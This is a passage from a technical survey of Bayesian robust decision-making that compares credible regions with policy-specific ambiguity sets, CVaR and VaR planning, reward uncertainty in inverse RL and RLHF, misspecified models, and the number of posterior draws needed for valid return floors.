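With the accurate posterior, optimizing CVaR raised it by only about two points and made no clear difference to the true return. The standard errors are between one and five points. With QVIRL, CVaR planning lowered the posterior mean return by 17 points and raised CVaR by less than one point. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward of a state 90% of the time, but the CVaR of a return depends on how the errors in different states combine, so good intervals for single rewards don't ensure a good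 estimate of the tail. Bajgar and colleagues write that CVaR planning lowered the mean return for every method, but with AVRIL it raised the mean from 5.4 to 27.1.

They didn't report such a comparison for the larger environments. But in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, they used QVIRL to select queries by the VaR of the policy loss, and this worked much better than selecting queries at random.

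*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* uses a posterior over rewards as well as transitions, and applies CVaR at each step rather than to the whole return. For rewards, it suggests standard models that are easy to update, such as a normal prior with normal observations.

Reward uncertainty also matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score well under a reward model learned from people's preferences. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single adjusted reward for each response. Its pessimistic form is

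−β log E[ exp(−r/β) ],

where β now controls how far training may move the language model from its starting point. If the reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this equals m − s²/(2β). The paper also describes methods that use the lowest score from several reward models or a low quantile of a learned reward distribution. Javed and colleagues had tried the same exponential formula in place of CVaR and obtained similar behaviour, but they applied it to the return of a whole policy.

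Adjusting each response separately is like using a rectangular set. The penalties add up, as in the chain of independent steps, even if the errors for different prompts would mostly cancel in the average reward.

### The missing test against credible regions

These experiments compare posterior methods with the mean reward, a single estimate, or a worst case over almost every reward. A direct test of credible regions against value-aware sets would build one of each from the same reward posterior at the same δ, optimize a policy against each, and compare the guaranteed and actual returns. No published study appears to have done this.

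The closest is *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, which includes a robust MDP over a 99% confidence ellipsoid of rewards. The paper's own return-risk model maximizes

x · μ − aθ‖x‖ − (1 − a) z′ √(xᵀΣx),

where μ and Σ are now the mean and covariance of the rewards, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and a is the weight on the mean. The constants θ and z′ allow for errors in the estimated reward distribution. This is the worst return over a set formed by adding a ball to an ellipsoid, so the model also solves a robust problem, with a set sized for the return. In the experiments, it beat both the robust MDP and BROIL on average return and on VaR at δ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15.

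The result doesn't isolate the effect of requiring the set to contain the true reward. The ellipsoid used a 99% confidence level, while the scores used 85% to 95%, so some of the ellipsoid's disadvantage may come from its stricter level. The planner also used samples of random rewards instead of a posterior over one fixed reward function, and the winning model had more settings to adjust.

The small problems used to test BROIL would reveal little about how the sets compare, because the sets differ less in size when there are few unknown weights. The gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues would be more informative. With a separate unknown reward for each of 64 cells and a Gaussian posterior, a 95% credible ellipsoid would have a radius of about 9.1 standard deviations, while the radii of the CVaR and VaR sets would stay at 2.06 and 1.645. QVIRL's reward posterior is Gaussian, so a planner could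 construct all three ellipsoids directly from it.

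## What the larger region still protects against

An ambiguity set fitted to one policy gives a guarantee for that policy if the posterior is right and the planner has computed the quantile accurately. A credible region gives up return, but its extra size can help when one of these conditions fails. Often the planner can get the same protection while giving up less return.

### Changing the policy later

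Lobo and colleagues point out that a credible region covers all policies at once. An operator can therefore change the policy later and still use the new policy's worst return over the same region as a valid lower bound.

A very small fitted set does not allow this. In the three-outcome example, the set containing only the model with a bad-state probability of 0.077 gives the exact 80% floor of 0.153. Suppose the operator switches to the alternative action from earlier, whose return equals the bad-state probability p. Its worst return over that set is 0.077, but its true return is below 0.077 with probability 80%.

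The half-spaces behind the VaR operator are safer, because each contains the true transition vector with probability at least 1 − δ/S. A new deterministic policy uses one action in each of the S states, so the half-spaces contain all of its true vectors with probability at least 1 − δ. The new policy's worst return over them is therefore a valid floor. It may be useless, though, because a half-space sets no limit in directions that didn't affect the old policy's return. In the example, the half-space allows every p from 0 to 0.077, so the floor for the alternative action is 0, the same as it would be without any data.

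A planner who still has the posterior can compute a new floor for the new policy. With RSVF, they can repeat the final test on the new value function. With a Gaussian posterior over rewards and known transitions, neither step is needed because the ellipsoid of radius 1.645 gives the exact 95% floor for every policy. Reuse is therefore a strong argument for the region mainly when the person changing the policy has the set but not the posterior, or when many floors must hold at the same time.

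For example, suppose the planner has a Gaussian posterior over rewards and wants to publish floors for 20 policies that all hold at once with 95% confidence. Allowing each floor a failure probability of 0.25% raises the radius from 1.645, the value for a single policy, to 2.81. With ten uncertain rewards, the credible ellipsoid has a radius of 4.28, so separate floors are higher for any list of up to about 5,000 policies. With only two uncertain rewards, the ellipsoid gives higher floors once the list reaches seven policies.

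To compare two policies, a planner needs a floor on the difference between their returns, because the policy with the higher floor can still be the worse of the two. A credible region provides such a floor, but a planner with posterior draws can instead compute the difference under each draw and take the δ-quantile of those differences.

### What the frequentist guarantee adds

Gupta explains the two kinds of guarantee with the example of an inventory manager who stocks many similar products and wants to limit stockouts. Under the frequentist guarantee, the manager's decisions exceed the limit for at most a fraction δ of products with the same true demand distribution. The Bayesian guarantee applies the same bound to products with the same sales data.

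The frequentist guarantee requires a larger set. Gupta proves that a closed convex set provides this guarantee for every linear constraint only if it is a confidence region, which contains the true parameter in at least a fraction 1 − δ of datasets. If the set misses the true parameter, a flat boundary separates the two, and the constraint defined by that boundary holds everywhere in the set but fails at the true parameter. A frequentist planner who wants protection for whatever decision the data may suggest therefore needs the larger set.

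The Bayesian guarantee holds only if the planner's choice uses no information that the posterior leaves out. In Gupta's counterexample, two decisions are equally good over the ambiguity set, but one fails if the unknown number is far above its posterior mean and the other if it is far below. If the choice between them depends on which side of the mean the true value lies, the failure probability can rise from δ to 2δ.

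The increase in failure probability can be larger with more policies. In the earlier example with ten reward functions, each of the ten actions has a floor of 1 at 90% confidence, and each returns less than 1 under a different reward function. Someone who knew the true reward function could always choose the action that returns less than its floor. Under a 90% credible region, the failure probability would stay at or below 10% however anyone chose the action.

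In a more ordinary case, which Gupta mentions, a planner uses a separate dataset to break a tie between decisions. Using that data well will probably improve the return, but the floor no longer has a known failure probability. The planner should add the new data to the posterior and recompute the floors.

### What survives as data grow

With enough data, the smaller sets can also meet the frequentist standard. Gupta proves that, in the limit of infinite data, solutions based on these sets violate each constraint in at most a fraction δ of datasets. The theorem requires some regularity conditions, constraints that are linear in the unknown quantities, and a single best decision under the true model.

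The best decision must be unique so that, with enough data, the planner's choice hardly varies from one dataset to another. The planner is then in effect bounding the return of a policy fixed in advance. If two policies are exactly tied, the choice continues to depend on chance errors, and the planner tends to pick the policy whose return the data overstate. With independent estimates and a 95% floor for each policy, the chosen policy's floor is above its true return in 9.75% of datasets.

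A near tie causes the same problem until there is enough data to tell the policies apart. Suppose two policies have true returns of 0.1 and 0, and after N observations the planner's independent estimates have standard errors of 1/√N. With a nearly flat prior, the chosen policy's 95% floor exceeds its true return in about 9% of datasets at N = 100, but in about 5% at N = 2,500. A planner with little data and many similar policies therefore can't rely on the theorem.

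### A wrong prior

A credible region and an exact quantile both use the posterior, so a bad prior affects both. The region may still offer some protection against a bad prior because its floor is lower than the posterior requires. In the three-outcome example, the planner's prior gives the bad end state a weight of 1. The table shows what happens to the two 80% floors if the correct weight is larger.

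| Correct prior weight for the bad end state | Probability that the exact quantile, 0.153, holds | Probability that the credible ball's floor, about 0, holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as assumed | 80% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 49% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 56% |

The ball's extra margin covers the smaller error but not the larger one. The planner could have obtained the same margin by computing the quantile at δ = 0.011 instead of 0.2. If the prior had ruled out the bad end state, both methods would have given a guarantee of 0.25, whatever the true probability.

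The margin also depends on the number of uncertain rewards, which is unrelated to how wrong the prior might be. Suppose that a Gaussian posterior over rewards has the right centre but standard deviations half as large as they should be, perhaps because the model treats a demonstrator as more reliable than they are. The exact 95% floor then fails with probability 21%. The floor from a credible ellipsoid fails with probability 11% with two uncertain rewards and 1.6% with ten. Doubling the standard deviations would restore the exact floor's intended 5% failure probability in both cases.

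Some of Gupta's smaller sets also have a safety margin, because their guarantees must hold for any amount of data. For a linear return, a fixed decision and a large dataset, the 95% lower bound from the Kullback–Leibler set fails about 0.7% of the time, and the one from the Chebyshev set fails less than 0.001% of the time. This margin may partly explain why the sets tolerated bad priors in the portfolio simulations. With 300 real observations, the Kullback–Leibler set's average return fell below that of the corresponding confidence region only once a false prior carried as much weight as about 299 additional observations.

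Gupta also generated 100 random priors at each of seven strengths, from 10% to 150% of the weight of the data. The smaller sets still generally outperformed the confidence regions. These tests support using the smaller sets with an imperfect prior, but only for one kind of portfolio problem.

### A wrong model family

More data eventually outweigh most bad priors, but they cannot correct a model family that excludes the truth. The posterior then narrows around the member closest to the truth, and the credible region narrows with it. A very flexible family does not always solve the problem, because Bayesian estimates in models with infinitely many parameters may converge to the wrong answer, as Gupta notes.

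Suppose the posterior standard deviation of a policy's return is σ/√N after N observations, but the model overstates the return by 0.1σ however large N is. The exact 95% floor is more likely to fail than to hold after about 270 observations. With ten uncertain rewards, the floor from a credible ellipsoid reaches that point after about 1,830 observations. The larger region delays the failure but can't prevent it, because its margin also shrinks as N grows, while the error stays at 0.1σ.

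In an MDP with a Dirichlet prior over every possible next state, the model family includes every transition vector. The model can still be wrong about the system, for example if the next state also depends on something the planner doesn't observe. Hierarchical models and growth equations make stronger assumptions about the transition vectors themselves.

### Sets that reach outside the family

A planner can use the ambiguity set to allow for a wrong model family. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) proposed a set of outcome distributions that are close, on average, to the models in the posterior but don't have to belong to the model family. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (Dellaporta et al., 2025) added another set built around the average model.

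Let Q be a candidate distribution of outcomes, and let P_θ be the model with parameters θ. Both sets use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, and a radius ε:

- the posterior-expectation set contains every Q for which the posterior average of KL(Q, P_θ) is at most ε;
- the posterior-predictive set contains every Q for which KL(Q, P̄) is at most ε, where P̄ is the posterior average of the distributions P_θ.

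The planner then minimizes the worst expected cost over the set. For the posterior-predictive set, the worst expected cost of a decision with cost f is

the minimum over γ > 0 of γε + γ ln E[ exp(f/γ) ],

with the expectation taken under P̄. The worst distribution multiplies the density of P̄ by exp(f/γ) and rescales it, so costly outcomes become more likely. This calculation fails if P̄ has tails that are too heavy. A normal model with unknown variance has this problem, because averaging over the variance produces a Student's t-distribution, for which the expectation can be infinite.

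The posterior-expectation set avoids the problem for exponential families, a class that includes the normal, exponential and categorical distributions. With a conjugate prior, which gives a posterior of the same form, Dellaporta and colleagues prove that

average KL(Q, P_θ) = KL(Q, P̂) + G,

where P̂ is a single member of the family and G is a number that depends on the posterior. The set is therefore a Kullback–Leibler ball around P̂ with radius ε − G, and it is empty if ε is below G. For a normal model and a linear cost, the worst expected cost is the mean plus √(2(ε − G)) standard deviations of the cost.

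With ε fixed, this margin does not shrink as data accumulate, unlike the margin of a credible region. Take a normal model with known standard deviation σ and a flat prior, so that G = 1/(2n) after n observations. With ε = 0.1, the worst mean lies 0.39σ from the estimate at n = 20 and 0.45σ at n = 2,000. For an exact 95% floor, the margins are 0.37σ and 0.04σ. A planner who fixes ε therefore keeps an allowance for a wrong model family even as more data remove doubt about the parameters.

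The remaining difficulty is choosing the radius ε. To contain the true distribution P\*, the posterior-expectation set needs a radius of at least KL(P\*, P̂) + G, and the planner doesn't know P\*. Dellaporta and colleagues give formulas for the case where the family is correct and suggest estimating the radius from data. They also show that the posterior-predictive set never needs a larger radius than the posterior-expectation set.

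The value of ε also does not translate directly into a failure probability. For the three-outcome transition, the posterior-expectation set has a minimum radius of 0.047, and its centre gives the bad end state a probability of 0.029, below the posterior mean of 0.048. At ε = 0.076, the worst return happens to equal the exact 80% floor of 0.153. With a smaller radius, the "worst case" can be better than the posterior mean return.

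Both sets also exclude any distribution that gives positive probability to an event with zero probability under the models. They can therefore protect against errors in the probabilities of known outcomes, but not against outcomes missing from the models.

Dellaporta and colleagues tested one wrong model family, in which a retailer modelled demand as normal when it followed a truncated normal distribution. Each of 500 datasets had 20 observations. They compared their two sets with Bayesian DRO, a method Shapiro and colleagues published in 2023 that averages the worst cases around different posterior models. When the calculation used 25 or 100 model samples, the posterior-expectation set gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of cost than their other set or Bayesian DRO. With 900 samples, all three performed similarly. The advantage seems to come largely from needing fewer samples,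 so the test is weak evidence of better protection against a wrong family.

On a portfolio of 28 stocks, the posterior-expectation set performed about as well as Bayesian DRO and took about 0.01 seconds to solve, while Bayesian DRO took several seconds. Neither experiment included a credible region. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) continues this work with robust Bayesian ambiguity sets.

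### Reward errors that deployment doesn't reveal

When the unknown is a reward function, the true reward may lie outside the family because the model omits something the person cares about. If the model is a weighted sum of features, no region of weights, however large, can represent a missing feature.

The planner can add an error e(s, a) to each modelled reward and limit its size. If every error can take any value between −η and η, the worst case lowers every policy's return by η/(1 − γ), because the entries of every occupancy vector sum to 1/(1 − γ). The guaranteed return then accounts for the error, but the choice of policy stays the same. If the planner allows errors only in states that the demonstrations never reached, the penalty is η times the expected discounted visits to those states, which gives the planner a reason to avoid them. A credible region over the original weights does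 not distinguish these states from the others, because it was built without the missing feature.

Deployment can reveal a wrong transition model, because the planner can compare observed transition frequencies with the model's predictions, but it may never reveal a wrong reward function. A policy that serves the person badly can still earn a high return under every reward function in the posterior, which leaves the planner with no record of returns below the guaranteed level from which to correct δ. The planner has to look for outside evidence, for example by asking the person to judge the policy's behaviour.

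An accidental margin is better than none if the planner has no idea how the posterior might be wrong. But its size depends on the number of unknowns and the shape of the region, so it is a poor substitute for a stricter δ, a wider posterior or an explicit error term.

### Too few draws in the tail

Posterior draws estimate extreme quantiles poorly, but this does not favour a larger region, because a region built by sampling needs the most extreme quantiles of all. With 30 states, 30 actions and δ = 0.05, each credible region may leave out only 1/18,000 of the posterior. Even with 18,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that none falls outside it.

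A safer rule is to take the most extreme of M independent draws and choose M so that this value lies beyond the required quantile with 95% probability. The table gives the smallest M for a single quantile.

| Quantity | Allowed failure probability | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of one credible region | 1 in 18,000 | about 54,000 |
| Next-step value in the VaR operator | 1 in 600 | about 1,800 |
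| Return of one fixed policy | 1 in 20 | 59 |

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* proves that its sampled regions are large enough only when the planner uses enough draws, and leaves the required number to future work. A planner can avoid sampling the tail by using Gupta's Chebyshev set, but that set would be very large at such a small failure probability.

### Choosing and certifying on the same draws

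Searching for a policy creates another sampling error. The planner chooses the policy with the highest floor estimated from the draws, and that estimate is often higher than the exact posterior quantile for that policy, which would still be a valid floor.

Suppose 100 policies have returns with independent standard normal posteriors, and the planner estimates each policy's 5% quantile by the fifth-lowest of 100 draws. The return of a policy fixed in advance falls below its estimate with probability 5% on average. For the policy with the highest estimate, the probability is typically about 12%, or about 5.5% with 10,000 draws per policy.

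A credible region with a large enough radius avoids this bias because it covers every policy the search might select. The planner could also avoid it by using enough draws to estimate every policy's floor accurately and simultaneously. With 30³⁰ deterministic policies, about 530,000 draws are enough, by a standard inequality, to keep every estimated failure probability within one percentage point of its true value.

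Fresh posterior draws are a much less demanding way to correct the bias from searching. The planner searches with one set of draws, fixes the policy, and then estimates the floor on its return with a new set. The lowest return under 59 new draws is at or below the exact 5% quantile with 95% probability, however long the search was. If the planner compares several finalists on the new draws and picks the best, the bias returns, and the winner needs another new set. Fresh draws correct only the calculation. They come from the same posterior, so they can't be used to check whether that posterior is right.

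The same procedure works for rewards. Javed and colleagues used 20 reward functions in their experiments, and the lowest return under 20 fresh draws would have only a 64% chance of being at or below the 5% quantile. For a fixed policy with a known occupancy vector, evaluating the 39 more reward functions needed to reach 59 takes 39 inner products. Drawing them may take longer, because successive draws from a random walk are correlated and 59 is the number needed when draws are independent.
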